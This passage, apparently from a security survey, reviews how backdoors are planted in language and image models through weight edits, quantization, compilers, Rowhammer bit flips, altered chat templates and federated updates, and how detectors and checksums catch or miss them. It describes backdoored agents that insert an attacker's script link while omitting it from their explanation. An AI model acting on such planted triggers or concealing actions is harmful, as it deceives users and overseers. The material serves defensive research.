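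On an 8-billion-parameter model for terminal agents, editing seven of more than 12,000 neurons gave an attack success rate of 98.8% with 23 training examples and 99.7% with 2,405. On a 27-billion-parameter model, the rates were 51.0% and 83.7%. Neither model produced the attack command on any of the untriggered test inputs. The researchers measured these rates by checking what the model would write next in recorded sessions, so the rates don't show how often a live agent would carry out the whole attack. *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* (Kobie, 2026) reports that Microsoft has not seen the technique in use.

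The edited 27-billion-parameter models solved 37 of 88 terminal tasks, while the original solved 41. Zeng and colleagues call the backdoor invisible to benchmarks, which is a slight overstatement. But with one attempt per task, the gap of four could easily be chance, so a user would have little reason to object.

Skill may be less of an obstacle than it sounds. An AI coding agent, Claude Code running Opus 4.5, found the core idea on its own in February 2026. The researchers then spent months formalising and testing it.

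### Edits across many models

*Weight-Space Backdoors*, also from Microsoft, tried direct edits on 18 models from 14 architecture families. It used the gradient of the loss to pick which weights to change. The best result was on Phi-2, where changing about 5,600 of the 2.78 billion parameters (about 0.0002%) made the model output a short fixed marker after the trigger. The search took 332 seconds. On eight ordinary prompts, the edited model's most likely next token matched the original's at every position tested.

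Only eight of the 18 models produced the marker in the main runs. Larger edits worked on two more, and a different trigger worked on another. When the target was a longer request formatted as a tool call, only three of ten models produced it exactly. Edits could also damage a model so badly that any user would notice. The perplexity of Phi-4-mini, a newer model, rose from about 33 to nearly 10,900.

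The paper is unusually explicit about what it did not establish:

- A success means that the exact output appeared in one generated text, so the results are not attack success rates.
- Eight prompts can't show that the edited Phi-2 behaves normally everywhere.
- The models wrote tool requests, but nobody tested whether an agent would carry them out.
- A failed run doesn't make a model immune. The largest model in the study, Gemma 4 with 31 billion parameters, resisted these edits but not Lazarus.

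### Testing before release

A weight holder can test whether the backdoor works before anyone downloads the model. By a standard rule of thumb, 613 successes in 613 trials imply, with 95% confidence, a true success rate above about 99.5% on similar prompts. If Mada's models had failed the test, another attempt would have taken little effort.

Someone who poisons web pages has no such assurance. In tests by Hu and colleagues, which counted a prompt as a success if any of 32 attempts worked, the attack success rate ranged from under 1% to roughly 92%, depending on the size of the model and the amount of poison. An outside contributor usually knows neither. The weight holder should therefore get a reliability rating close to a full trainer's and well above a contributor's.

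The attacker still can't test what happens after the download. Agent programs differ in how they expect a model to write a command, and text in the wrong format does nothing. The Lazarus researchers trained one edit to cover many formats. It succeeded 26% and 75% of the time on two agent programs whose formats were in its training data, and 40% on one whose format was not. Converting the weights can also break an edit. In *Weight-Space Backdoors*, three models produced the exact output before a simulated rounding to 8 bits, and none did afterwards. However, an attacker who expects compression can plan for it, and some backdoors become active only after the model is compressed.

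### What the user can undo

Retraining from scratch removes every change a weight holder has made. This helps little with a large language model, because people download such models to avoid paying for training.

Fine-tuning is affordable but less dependable, because an attacker can prepare a backdoor to survive it, as in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*. In *Dormant Backdoor*, Li, Wang and colleagues make the victim's own fine-tuning part of the attack. A defender who fine-tunes a suspect model should then retest it instead of assuming the risk has fallen.

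The weight holder's main disadvantage compared with a full trainer is that a clean original exists. If a file should match the developer's release, a checksum exposes any edit, even a provably hidden one. Edits are harder to detect in a model that is supposed to differ from the release, such as a fine-tuned variant.

*Weight-Space Backdoors* compared three altered copies of one model with the original. The outlier score below is the number of standard deviations by which the most-changed row of weights stood out from the rest. The check's threshold for flagging a model was 3.

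| What someone did to the model | Weight matrices changed | Highest outlier score | Outputs that leaked the planted text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Edited weights directly | 3 | 20.4 | 0 of 39 |
| Planted a backdoor with LoRA | 196 | 14.6 | 31 of 39 |
| Fine-tuned harmlessly with LoRA | 196 | 14.1 | — |

The check flagged all three models, including the harmless one. The direct edit looks different from fine-tuning because it changed only three matrices, but the backdoored and harmless LoRA models look almost the same. A second test, modelled on *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), tried to make the models repeat text they had memorised. It exposed the LoRA backdoor but not the direct edit. One model of each kind is too few to measure accuracy, but these results are a good reason to run both tests.

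An attacker can try to make an edit harder to detect. The same paper reports nine completed attempts to plant a backdoor while keeping the changes below the detectors' thresholds, and none produced the exact output. This suggests a trade-off between avoiding detection and making the backdoor work, though a more patient attacker might do better.

The Lazarus results show that a scanner can detect direct edits without the original model, because the edits leave unusually shaped neurons. *Model-as-a-Trojan* is therefore too strong on direct edits when it claims that, without the original, no scanner can tell a hidden behaviour in the weights from any other ability until the trigger appears. A detector that looked for the unusual neurons caught 32 of 35 edited models and wrongly flagged 3 of 31 clean ones. All the edited models were variants of the same three originals, and the detector had trained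 on other variants of those three, so it would probably do worse on an unfamiliar attack.

General-purpose AI models also did fairly well as auditors. GPT-6 Astra identified 73% of the edited models but cleared almost none of the clean ones. Claude Opus 5.5 cleared 93% of the clean models, but also 41% of the edited ones.

False alarms would be a serious problem on a large download site. If one model in a thousand had a backdoor and the detector performed as it did in the test, only about one in a hundred flagged models would have a backdoor. A site could use the detector to choose which models to investigate, but the company would do better to download the developer's original release and fine-tune that itself.

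## Rating those who convert, compile and run the model

Even if the company fine-tunes the developer's original release itself, it still has to quantize the result, load it on a server and set it up. These steps can introduce a backdoor, or activate one that did nothing while the company was testing. The deployment operators who do this work could do either deliberately. In most published attacks, though, the operator is honest, and the attacker supplied the model, the conversion tool or a settings file, or shares the operator's hardware.

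### Quantization

A full-precision weight takes up 16 or 32 bits of memory, and quantization reduces this to 8, 4 or even 2. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting LLM Quantization*, explain how the simplest methods work. A program splits the weights into blocks and divides every weight in a block by the size of the largest. It then rounds each result to the nearest entry in a short list of allowed values. Suppose a block contains four weights and the allowed values are −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1 (real lists are longer):

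| Original weight | Divided by 0.80 | Rounded | Weight in the quantized model | Originals that give the same result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.80 | 1.00 | 1 | 0.80 | Kept fixed, because it sets the scale |
| 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.20 to 0.60 |
| −0.12 | −0.15 | 0 | 0 | −0.20 to 0.20 |
| 0.05 | 0.06 | 0 | 0 | −0.20 to 0.20 |

If someone changed the second weight from 0.31 to 0.55, the full-precision model would change but the quantized one would not. An attacker who adjusts billions of weights within such ranges can make a model that behaves well at full precision and badly once somebody quantizes it.

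Hong, Panaitescu and colleagues (2021), in *Qu-ANTI-zation*, did something similar with image classifiers. They trained each network on a loss that scored the full-precision version and several rounded versions together:

$$\ell(f(x),y)+\lambda\sum_b\bigl[\alpha\,\ell(f(x_t),y)+\beta\,\ell(Q_b(x_t),y_t)\bigr]$$

Here $f$ is the full-precision network, $Q_b$ is the same network rounded to $b$ bits, $x_t$ is a picture with the trigger, $y$ is the correct label and $y_t$ is the label the attacker wants. The terms containing $f$ train the full-precision network to label pictures correctly even when the trigger is present, while the last term trains the rounded networks to output $y_t$ when they are given the trigger.

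On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate for three networks was between 9% and 29% at full precision and between 96% and 100% at 4 bits. At 8 bits, it exceeded 96% for two of the networks but was only 31% for the third. *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026) repeated the experiment and got more than 90% at 8 bits.

Egashira and colleagues brought the idea to language models with a method in three steps:

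1. Fine-tune a model to misbehave, and quantize it.
2. For every weight, work out the range of values that would round to the same result.
3. Train the bad behaviour out of the full-precision model, moving any weight that leaves its range back to the edge.

The finished model passes tests at full precision, but anyone who quantizes it with the expected method gets exactly the malicious model from step 1. The third step took under an hour and a half for a model with a billion parameters.

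Users often run the quantization methods in that study themselves. Many people instead download models in GGUF, a file format for running quantized models on ordinary computers. Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025) attacked GGUF's most popular quantization methods, called k-quants, in *Mind the Gap*. A k-quant searches for the scale that gives the smallest rounding error across a block of weights, so changing one weight can affect how the others round, and the attacker can't calculate exact ranges. The researchers approximated them by letting each weight move only between its original and rounded values, and by freezing the weights that mattered most for the scales.

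Both studies taught models to write insecure code when quantized. The scores below give the share of code samples in which an automatic scanner found no vulnerability:

| Model | Quantization method | Original model, full precision | Attacked model, full precision | Attacked model, quantized |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| StarCoder-3b | 8-bit | 70.5% | 82.6% | 2.8% |
| Phi-2 | 8-bit | 78.2% | 98.0% | 18.5% |
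| Llama 3.1 8B | GGUF, 4-bit | 71.5% | 99.9% | 20.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | GGUF, 6-bit | 71.5% | 100.0% | 19.0% |

At full precision, the attacked models wrote safer code than the originals, which would make them attractive to a company choosing a coding assistant. After quantization, ordinary coding benchmarks still showed little sign of the attack. StarCoder-3b solved 20.2% of the problems in one benchmark before the attack and 19.8% after the attack and quantization.

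The same technique made other models mention a fast-food chain or refuse harmless requests. Refusals were harder to plant. The quantized versions of Llama 3.1 8B refused 22% to 29% of requests when the attacker targeted a single format.

### Who plants it, and who sets it off

The attacker in these studies is the model's publisher, who may be its trainer or someone who altered the weights later. The malicious behaviour first appears when somebody else converts the model. Because k-quants need more computing than simpler methods, volunteers often do the conversion and upload the results. A user can therefore get a malicious file from an honest volunteer who used a tool that had not been tampered with.

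The publisher has to guess which quantization method people will use. *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* separates an insider, such as a vendor who knows the method in advance, from an outsider who doesn't. An outsider can target several methods at once. *Mind the Gap* targeted nine GGUF formats with one version of Llama 3.1 8B, whose rate of secure code fell from 100% before quantization to between 11% and 44% after it, depending on the format. The technique worked only partly with two other popular quantizers. On a small model, both led to plenty of insecure code, but the planted brand name appeared in only about 1% of answers.

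In *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (late 2026), the attacker publishes only a LoRA adapter, leaves the base model unchanged and doesn't need to know the user's quantization settings. *AGENTQ* (also late 2026) extends the attack from models that write text to agents that use tools, which gives the attacker more to gain.

A dishonest operator can attack more directly by tampering with the quantization itself. *Hijacking a Trusted LLM* cites earlier attacks that inserted a backdoor during quantization, or used a compromised tool that rounded weights in the direction the attacker wanted. A defender can catch this by quantizing the original weights again with a clean copy of the tool and comparing the files. This check would not catch a malicious publisher's model, because an honest conversion of that model also produces the malicious version.

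### Testing the quantized model

To catch a malicious publisher, the company should test the file it will actually run. This should work against both attacks on language models described above. Their quantized models misbehave for everyone, without a trigger in the input, so they aren't strictly backdoors, and a security test on ordinary coding requests would reveal the misbehavior. Hong and colleagues' networks are harder to catch because they misbehave only when quantized and given an input that contains the trigger. A tester who doesn't know the trigger would have to run a backdoor detector on the quantized model.

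Adding a little random noise to the weights before quantizing can also disrupt the attack, because it pushes some weights out of their ranges. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 raised the quantized Phi-2's share of secure code from 18.5% to 97.5% and preserved its coding ability. A tenth of that noise raised the share only to 32.6%, and ten times as much ruined the model. The right amount varies between models. For Llama 3.1 8B, 0.0001 was enough, and 0.001 caused noticeable damage.

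Adding noise didn't remove Hong and colleagues' backdoor, whose success rate stayed near 99%, perhaps because their training method doesn't depend on keeping each weight within a calculated range. Fine-tuning every layer did remove it. That is somewhat reassuring for the company, which fine-tunes before it quantizes, but a light fine-tune of a large language model may not change the weights enough. When Hong and colleagues retrained only the last layer of a backdoored network for a new task, the network still assigned 70% of pictures with the trigger to a single class. *Quantization as a Malicious Task* (2026) proposes removing such backdoors by task arithmetic, which adds and subtracts the differences between models' weights.

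### Compilation

A compiler translates a model into machine code that runs quickly on a particular chip. In *ImpNet*, Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) modified TVM, a widely used compiler, to insert a backdoor during translation. The attacker never touches the training data, the architecture file or the weights. The modified compiler adds a small trigger detector to the program, which gives the attacker's answer instead of the model's when the trigger is present.

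The trigger is a pattern of repetition. In text, it can be the spacing between successive uses of the word "and", so a writer with some skill can produce a natural-looking passage containing it. In a picture, the attacker shifts some colour values by a single shade in a 10-by-10-pixel patch. The attack success rate was 100% for both kinds of model, and clean accuracy didn't change. These scores are less surprising here than for a trained backdoor, because the compiler adds an exact rule that the model doesn't have to learn.

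Clifford and colleagues call the backdoor undetectable to a black-box tester, but their argument is weaker than Goldwasser and colleagues' proof about signatures. It relies on the number of possible triggers. The example in text uses seven spacings with up to nine possible lengths each, which gives

$$9^7\approx 4.8\text{ million}\approx 2^{22}$$

patterns. The chosen one never appears in Wikipedia, so nobody is likely to type it by accident. But a tester who knew the style of trigger could try 4.8 million inputs on a small classifier. The picture version has $2^{300}$ patterns, which is far too many to search. In either case, someone who captured a triggered input could reuse its pattern, which isn't possible with a signature.

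An attacker could get this access in three ways:

- Publish a model that is already compiled.
- Distribute a compiler as a finished program whose source code users can't or don't check.
- Contribute a new component to an open-source compiler, such as support for a new chip.

The last two put the attacker in much the same position as a training-code author.

Checks on the data and weights don't find a backdoor that the compiler adds, and retraining doesn't help if the company uses the same compiler afterwards. Clifford and colleagues looked for the backdoor in a compiled language model with a tool that turns machine code back into readable code. The backdoor had added about 600 lines to a function of 12,000 lines, in a program of several tens of thousands. They think an investigator who knew the attack could find it, but they consider detection from the compiled file intractable in general.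 A digital signature on the file would show only who released it. They recommend refusing precompiled models and compilers that nobody can verify, and recording where every tool came from.

They also suggest running the model twice, once with a little random noise added to the input. The noise would break the trigger, so a large difference between the answers would be suspicious. This doubles the computation, and an attacker could design a trigger that survives noise.

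### An honest compiler can activate a backdoor

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, found that a publisher can plant a backdoor that an official, unmodified compiler activates. The attack uses tiny rounding errors in computer arithmetic. Suppose a computer kept only four significant digits. Adding 0.4 to 1,000 twice would give 1,000, because rounding removes each 0.4, but adding the two 0.4s together first would give 1,001. Compilers change the order of calculations to save time, so a compiled model's outputs differ slightly from the original's. In Chen and colleagues' tests on ordinary models, the differences were less than a millionth and never changed an answer.

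To exploit one of these differences, the attacker finds a trigger that produces unusually large values in an early layer, then sets a threshold between the value the original model calculates and the slightly different one the compiled model calculates. Only a triggered input in the compiled model crosses the threshold. The attacker then trains the remaining layers to produce the chosen answer when an input crosses it.

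In tests on six models and three compilers, the attack success rate was 100% after compilation and no better than chance before it. Four backdoor detectors found no backdoor in the uncompiled models. The compiled and uncompiled models gave the same answer on every ordinary test input, so comparing them on such inputs would not have revealed the attack either. In the main tests the attacker knew which compiler the victim would use, but the attack also worked when the victim used a different one.

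Chen and colleagues also examined the 100 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, a large site for sharing models. In 31 of them, they found inputs for which compilation changed the answer. They call these inputs natural triggers, but they are probably less dangerous than the name suggests. The search starts from inputs on which the model's top two answers are almost tied, so a tiny error can decide between them. Nobody planted them, and they give an attacker little choice of answer.

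As with quantization, the company should run backdoor detectors on the version it will use. Compiled models make this harder because they usually lack the functions for calculating gradients, which many detectors need. The company could also send a sample of real requests to the uncompiled model and investigate any that get a clearly different answer from the compiled one. That would work against both ImpNet and an honest compiler's errors, but only if the sample included a triggered request. For a language model, the company would also have to switch off random sampling, which can make answers vary even between runs of the same model.

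### Flipping bits in a running model

A server keeps a model's weights in memory as bits, each stored as a small electric charge. In a Rowhammer attack, the attacker repeatedly reads one row of memory cells, which can make charge leak from neighbouring rows until some of their bits flip. The attacker can do this with an ordinary program on the same machine, without permission to read or write the model's memory.

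Rakin and colleagues' *TBT* (2019) was the first attempt to plant a backdoor in a deployed model by flipping its bits. Flipping 84 of an image classifier's 88 million bits made it assign 92% of test images containing the trigger to the attacker's chosen class. But the method assumed that the attacker could flip any bit. In *Don't Knock! Rowhammer at the Backdoor of DNN Models* (2021), Tol, Islam and colleagues criticised such simulations as often unrealistic and carried out the first complete attack on real hardware.

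A rough calculation shows the difficulty. In one set of measurements, only about 0.05% of memory cells could flip. The attacker can choose where in memory to place a piece of the model, but only in whole pages of 32,768 bits. If vulnerable cells were scattered at random across 262,000 pages, the number of pages with a vulnerable cell in one particular position would be about

$$262{,}000\times0.0005\approx131$$

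For two particular positions in the same page, it would be

$$262{,}000\times0.0005^2\approx0.07$$

so there would probably be no suitable page at all. This is why Tol and colleagues limited their attack to one flip per page. Even then, hammering a page usually flips other vulnerable bits in it as well.

Roy, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ROBBIN*, plan for those extra flips. They first map which bits flip reliably on a particular memory module. They then search for an arrangement of the model in memory in which all the flips together produce the backdoor. On three commercial modules, their attack needed fewer flips than Tol and colleagues' method and succeeded more often. These results are for models with 8-bit weights:

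| Attack | Network | Bits flipped | Attack success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tol and colleagues | ResNet-20 | 100–115 | 83–87% |
| Roy and colleagues | ResNet-20 | 70–86 | About 90% |
| Tol and colleagues | VGG-16 | 539–3,409 | About 63% |
| Roy and colleagues | VGG-16 | 201–434 | Over 90% |

OneFlip, an earlier attack, requires only a single flip in theory. When Roy and colleagues ran it on their most vulnerable module, unintended flips lowered its success rate on ResNet-20 to 66.7% and the network's clean accuracy to 64.2%. Counting the intended flips is therefore a poor way to compare these attacks.

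Roy and colleagues' success rates also need correcting, because their trigger often works without the attack. The trigger is a patch optimised to push pictures towards the target class, and it fooled a ResNet-20 with no flipped bits 62% of the time at 8-bit precision and 49% at full precision. In the same test, the rates rose to 95% and 90% after the attack, so the flipped bits added 33 and 41 percentage points. Clean accuracy at 8-bit precision also fell from 90.7% to about 85%, which an operator who monitored accuracy might notice.

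The attacker must be able to run programs on the same physical machine as the model, know the model's weights, profile the memory beforehand and influence where the model is placed in it, but doesn't need an account with special privileges. Someone who rents space on a shared cloud server might manage all this against a public model. The company in the example runs its assistant on its own servers, so an attacker would first have to gain access to those servers. An operator with full control of the server doesn't need Rowhammer, since they could replace the weights directly.

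This backdoor exists only in memory and disappears when someone reloads the model from disk. An investigator who copied the file from disk would find clean weights and a correct checksum. The operator would have to check the weights in memory while the model is running to catch the attack. Roy and colleagues suggest keeping the model off vulnerable memory pages, which reduced the success rate to that of the trigger alone. How much memory this rules out depends on the hardware, since between 7% and 61% of the pages on their modules were vulnerable.

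All these backdoors were in image classifiers, and Roy and colleagues leave language models to later work. Breaking a language model is much easier than planting a backdoor in one. *SBFA* (2025) reports breaking one by flipping a single bit, but the damage doesn't depend on a trigger. Large language models also usually run on graphics processors, which have their own memory. *GPUHammer* (2025) was the first to flip bits there with Rowhammer, and it lowered models' accuracy by up to 80%. Error-correcting memory, which repairs small numbers of flipped bits, stopped such attacks until *GPUThor* (2026) found access patterns that work on processors with that protection.

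### Chat templates and system prompts

The simplest attack at this stage changes only the chat template, a short program that formats conversations for the model. It runs every time someone uses the model. A GGUF file stores the template with the weights, and few users look at the template.

For *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Hofman and colleagues added fewer than ten lines to such templates. If $T(m)$ is the prompt that the honest template makes from a conversation $m$, the altered template produces

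$$T'(m)=\begin{cases}\text{hidden instruction}+T(m) & \text{if the latest user message contains the trigger}\\ T(m) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The attacker puts the hidden instruction at the top of the prompt, where the operator's instructions normally go. Without the trigger, the prompt is unchanged, so ordinary tests don't detect the attack.

The researchers tested 18 models from seven families, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. When the instruction was to give plausible wrong answers, average accuracy on factual questions fell from 90% to 15% with the trigger. Without the trigger, accuracy changed by less than two percentage points on average. When the instruction was to include the attacker's link, models did so in about 90% of answers if the link was visible, 81% if it was in a hidden comment and 67% if they had to encode it.

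The attack worked similarly on four inference engines, the programs that load and run models. Success rates were on average within 5% of those on the first engine. The test covered only three of the 18 models, but the result is plausible for the others because every engine runs the template before the model receives any input.

Models that follow instructions more faithfully were generally more vulnerable, so a defender who chooses a better model can make the attack more reliable. The results for agents were less uniform. In one benchmark, the attacker succeeded in 69%, 61% and 19% of triggered tasks for three models. The most resistant model often ran out of space while reasoning, or reasoned only about the user's task, so its low score doesn't show that it detected the attack.

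Agents often have defences against prompt injection, in which a web page or email contains malicious instructions. Most of the defences tested here made almost no difference, because they examine outside material, while the template adds its instruction as if it came from the operator. One defence cut the attack's success rate on one model from 83% to 36%, but it also stopped that model from completing any ordinary tasks.

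The demonstration closest to the example company used a popular coding agent. When a developer typed a natural phrase asking the agent to prepare a web application for release, the agent did the work but also added a link to the attacker's script, and didn't mention the link in its explanation.

An attacker only has to alter the template in a downloaded file and upload the result under a convincing name. The altered files passed every automatic security scan on Hugging Face. Fogel and colleagues reported the attack to Hugging Face and to LM Studio, which makes a program for running models locally, but neither had committed to a fix when the paper came out. Two of the four researchers work for Pillar Security, which has a commercial interest in the problem, but anyone with a GGUF file can check how the mechanism works.

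*BadTemplate* (2026) describes a variant that is easier to find. Its template adds the same hidden instruction to every prompt, telling the model how to respond if the trigger appears, so the model has to recognise the trigger itself. An operator who looked at any finished prompt would see the instruction, whereas Fogel and colleagues' version shows nothing until someone types the trigger.

An operator who writes the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of each conversation, can add such an instruction without changing the template. Unlike the template attack, this requires control of the deployed system, and the instruction isn't copied along with the model file.

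A template is readable text, so a defender can check it much more easily than weights. The company should extract the template from its GGUF file and compare it line by line with the one the developer published. Many organisations customise their templates for good reasons, so a difference isn't proof of an attack, but someone should be able to explain each one. Fogel and colleagues also suggest scanning for templates that search a user's message for a particular phrase and then add instructions, though an attacker could disguise that code. The company can also log the complete prompts that the template produces and the model receives. Disguised code still has to put its instruction into the prompt in a form the model can follow, so the log would record the instruction the first time anyone used the trigger.

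## Testing whether each tier contains the one below

People handle a model in roughly this order: contributor, curator, code author, full trainer, weight holder, operator. Treating this order as a ranking of power assumes that each tier contains the one below it. One tier contains another if an attacker in it can bring about every backdoor that an attacker in the other can, under the same inspection.

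Researchers in other areas of security already compare attackers this way. Rothstein-Morris and Sun (2018), in *Quantifying Attacker Capability Via Model Checking Multiple Properties (Extended Version)*, studied a water treatment plant and defined an attacker's capability as the set of safety requirements that the attacker can break. One attacker is less capable than another if the second can break everything the first can. For backdoors, let $B_I(T)$ be the set of backdoors that a holder of tier $T$ can plant without inspection $I$ catching them. Tier $T$ contains tier $U$ under that inspection if

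$$B_I(U)\subseteq B_I(T)$$

An attacker with more options isn't necessarily stronger. Rothstein-Morris and Sun point out that an attacker with many ways to learn a small part of a secret is weaker than one with a single way to learn all of it.

To test a claimed ranking, take each pair of neighbouring tiers and work through these steps:

1. Describe the backdoor fully, including its trigger, its behaviour, which models it must reach and how long it must last.
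2. List what honest parties will inspect and what they can compare it with.
3. Try to write out how the higher attacker would produce the same result.
4. Look for a backdoor that the lower attacker can plant and the higher one can't. A single example refutes containment.
5. Swap the two attackers and repeat. If neither contains the other, record them as incomparable instead of picking an order.

Rankings most often go wrong at the first step, because people describe what a backdoor does to one model but not how many models it reaches.

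### Comparing finished models only

If all that matters is how one finished model behaves, a higher attacker can usually achieve what a lower one can. A curator can add the documents that a contributor would have written, and a code author can make the data loader generate them during training. A full trainer can do either. A weight holder with enough computing power can train a model on the poisoned examples and replace the victim's file with the result, which is how *Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning* (2024) reduces data poisoning to model poisoning. An operator can load the same poisoned model on the server.

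By this measure the order looks strict, except that the full trainer and the weight holder tie, because both can deliver any weights they like. But "enough computing power" is a large assumption. Repeating a poisoned pretraining run costs as much as the original, and the weight holder may not have the data. Fine-tuning can imitate many published backdoors for a few dollars, but an imitation may behave differently on inputs that nobody tested.

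Sometimes the lower attacker can copy the higher one too. In *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022) compared two dishonest users of a system in which many people train a shared model. One can send the server any update they like. The other can only make up data and must compute the update from it honestly. For certain systems with convex losses (bowl-shaped, with no separate valleys where training can get stuck), the researchers proved that if the first user can steer the shared model to some target, the second can use a suitable dataset to get it as close to that target as they want.

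The theorem doesn't limit the size of that dataset, and the losses of deep networks aren't convex, so it is of little use to someone with 250 poisoned documents. But it is a reason not to rank by behaviour alone, because the two users differ mainly in what an inspector would see. Only the user who made up data can hand over the whole dataset and prove that every computation was honest.

### The same pairs under inspection

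A curator can do almost everything a contributor can. If an auditor reads only the final dataset, a page the curator inserted looks like any other. But if the auditor compares the dataset with the raw crawl, the curator's page will be missing from the crawl, unlike a contributor's. The curator could avoid this by publishing the page on the web first, but would then have to wait for a crawler, as contributors do, with no guarantee that it would be collected. A contributor's page may also enter the training sets of several developers, while the curator controls only one.

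Neither the curator nor the code author contains the other, because each can evade a check that can catch the other. An audit of the stored data misses the code author, and a review of the source code misses the curator. The code author may never see the data, and then can't choose which private examples to poison. *Threat Modeling for AI* (2025) considers an attacker who compromises the library that makes altered copies of examples during training, such as rotated pictures. Developers rarely keep these copies, because that would mean storing a new version of the dataset for every pass, so this attacker can be much less careful than the curator about hiding changes. The changes also disappear after use, whereas a change to the stored data affects every model later trained on it until someone restores an older version.

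The full-trainer tier contains the code-author tier if the customer inspects only the finished model, because a trainer can run the same malicious code. Containment fails if the customer can repeat the training exactly with the public library. The weights would then match if the backdoor came from the library, but not if the trainer had made a change of their own. A code author can also reach models from unrelated trainers through a popular library.

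The order of manufacture puts the weight holder above the full trainer, but the trainer's tier contains the weight holder's. The trainer can make any edit before publishing the file, and the edited file will match the published checksum. If a weight holder makes the same edit later, the file will fail that check. The weight holder's tier doesn't contain the contributor's either, four places down. Poisoned data can affect every model trained on it, including one that a developer retrains from scratch, while a weight edit is lost when the file is replaced. If the company with the coding assistant moves to next year's version of its model, it leaves behind any edit to the old download, but the same poisoned web page may have been in the training data for both versions.

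Neither the operator tier nor the weight holder tier contains the other. An operator can flip bits in memory and leave the file on disk clean, which avoids detection by a file check that would expose the weight holder. But the weight holder's edit reaches everyone who copies the file, while the operator's affects one system and can't influence the next version of the model unless the developer trains that version on saved conversations. In that case, an operator who can alter those conversations is also a data contributor.

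### The argument for a single ladder

A single ladder is simple enough to use in a meeting, and it errs on the side of caution. A company that overrates an attacker wastes money on checks, which is usually better than missing a backdoor. The ladder also has formal support. *Systematic Classification of Attackers via Bounded Model Checking* (2019) relies on monotonicity, which means that if an attacker succeeds, anyone with the same capabilities and more also succeeds. A defender can therefore find the weakest attackers who succeed and treat everyone above them as dangerous.

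A higher-ranked attacker is guaranteed to be able to do at least as much as a lower-ranked one only if they keep all of the lower-ranked attacker's access. A full trainer who controls the data can do everything a data curator can and more, but an attacker who has the weights and no control over the data can't, even if they are ranked above the curator.

A defence against a high tier of the ladder does not always stop the lower ones. A checksum, for example, exposes a weight holder's edit but not a poisoned web page. Li, Jiang and colleagues concluded that such a defence does stop the lower ones in their three scenarios. If that were true of the whole ladder, it would be the ladder's most useful property, because a company with a small budget could prepare for only the strongest attacker.

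The experimental evidence is more mixed. Abad and colleagues, who ran about 3,000 tests of backdoor defences, say that a defence which works in the worst case doesn't always work in simpler ones. Their example is a training-data filter that left BadNets with an attack success rate of 93.8%. This is weak evidence, because the filter also did little to reduce attack success in their other comparisons. Their tests of detectors are more informative. The detectors generally found successful BadNets backdoors, which require the attacker to set the labels, but missed successful *Narcissus* backdoors, which don't.

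Even that result doesn't disprove containment, since the stronger contributor, who can set labels, can also leave them correct and use *Narcissus*. The detectors had stopped this contributor's usual attack, but the contributor could still switch to one that worked. Guo and colleagues similarly observe that each defence usually works well only under a specific threat model.

The promise is much more likely to hold for defences that limit what the running system can do, whatever caused the behaviour. If the coding assistant can't reach the internet, it can't download an attacker's program, whether the backdoor came from a web page or an edited file. An operator who controls the network settings could remove that restriction, so even this defence doesn't cover every tier.

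### Federated participants

Some attackers don't fit naturally into any tier. In federated learning, many devices or organisations train a shared model without pooling their data. For example, a company can train its phone keyboard to predict words without collecting anyone's messages. In each round, a server sends the current model to a random group of participants. Each participant trains it on their own data and returns the change in the weights, and the server combines these changes.

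Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) asked in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* what a malicious participant could do. This attacker controls their own data, training and the update they send, so they are a full trainer on a very small scale. They receive a copy of the whole model in each round the server selects them for, but can change the shared version only through their updates. They don't control how the server combines updates or what the other participants do.

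If $G$ is the current model, $L_i$ is participant $i$'s version of it, $n$ is the total number of participants and $\eta$ is a setting that controls the size of each step, the server computes

$$G_{\text{new}}=G+\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_i (L_i-G)$$

A participant who only trains on poisoned data has little effect, because the honest updates outweigh theirs. In model replacement, the participant trains a backdoored model $X$ and multiplies its difference from $G$ by $n/\eta$ to cancel the server's shrinking of each update. Near the end of training, the honest updates largely cancel one another, so the new shared model is close to $X$.

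On CIFAR-10, with 100 participants, an attacker who controlled one of them did as well as a data poisoner who controlled 20. In a word-prediction task with about 80,000 participants, 8 attackers were enough to reach 50% success on the backdoor. Bagdasaryan and colleagues report in one place that matching this took 400 data poisoners, and in another that it took 2.5% of participants (about 2,000). Either figure is at least 50 times the number of attackers. A single attacker chosen for a single round immediately raised the backdoor's success to almost 100%, but the backdoor gradually faded as honest participants kept training.

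*Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) describes model replacement as less realistic in practical systems and notes that a lone participant's backdoor may disappear over later rounds. But the attacker may get more chances, because participants often keep updating a federated model after its release.

In behaviour, the participant tier contains the tier of contributors who can only poison data, because a participant can train honestly on the same poisoned data. Under inspection, it depends on which attack the participant uses. A server that can see individual updates may reject an enlarged one as suspicious. But many federated systems protect participants' privacy with secure aggregation, which lets the server see only the combined update. The server then can't tell whether anyone sent a strange update, or who did, so secure aggregation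 gives the participant much more usable power without changing their access.

Participants can also work together. Gao and colleagues describe an attack in which several participants each train on a different piece of the trigger. The full pattern activates the backdoor, though no single piece does. A ranking of individual roles does not cover groups like this.

Newer systems create more roles of this kind. In *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning*, Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026) removed the central server and had organisations exchange adapters directly with their neighbours. One malicious organisation could backdoor the adapters of others that had never trained on a poisoned example, with an average attack success rate of 48% to 63% among its neighbours. When each organisation first tested the behaviour of incoming adapters against that of its own, the rate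 fell to at most 2.2%.

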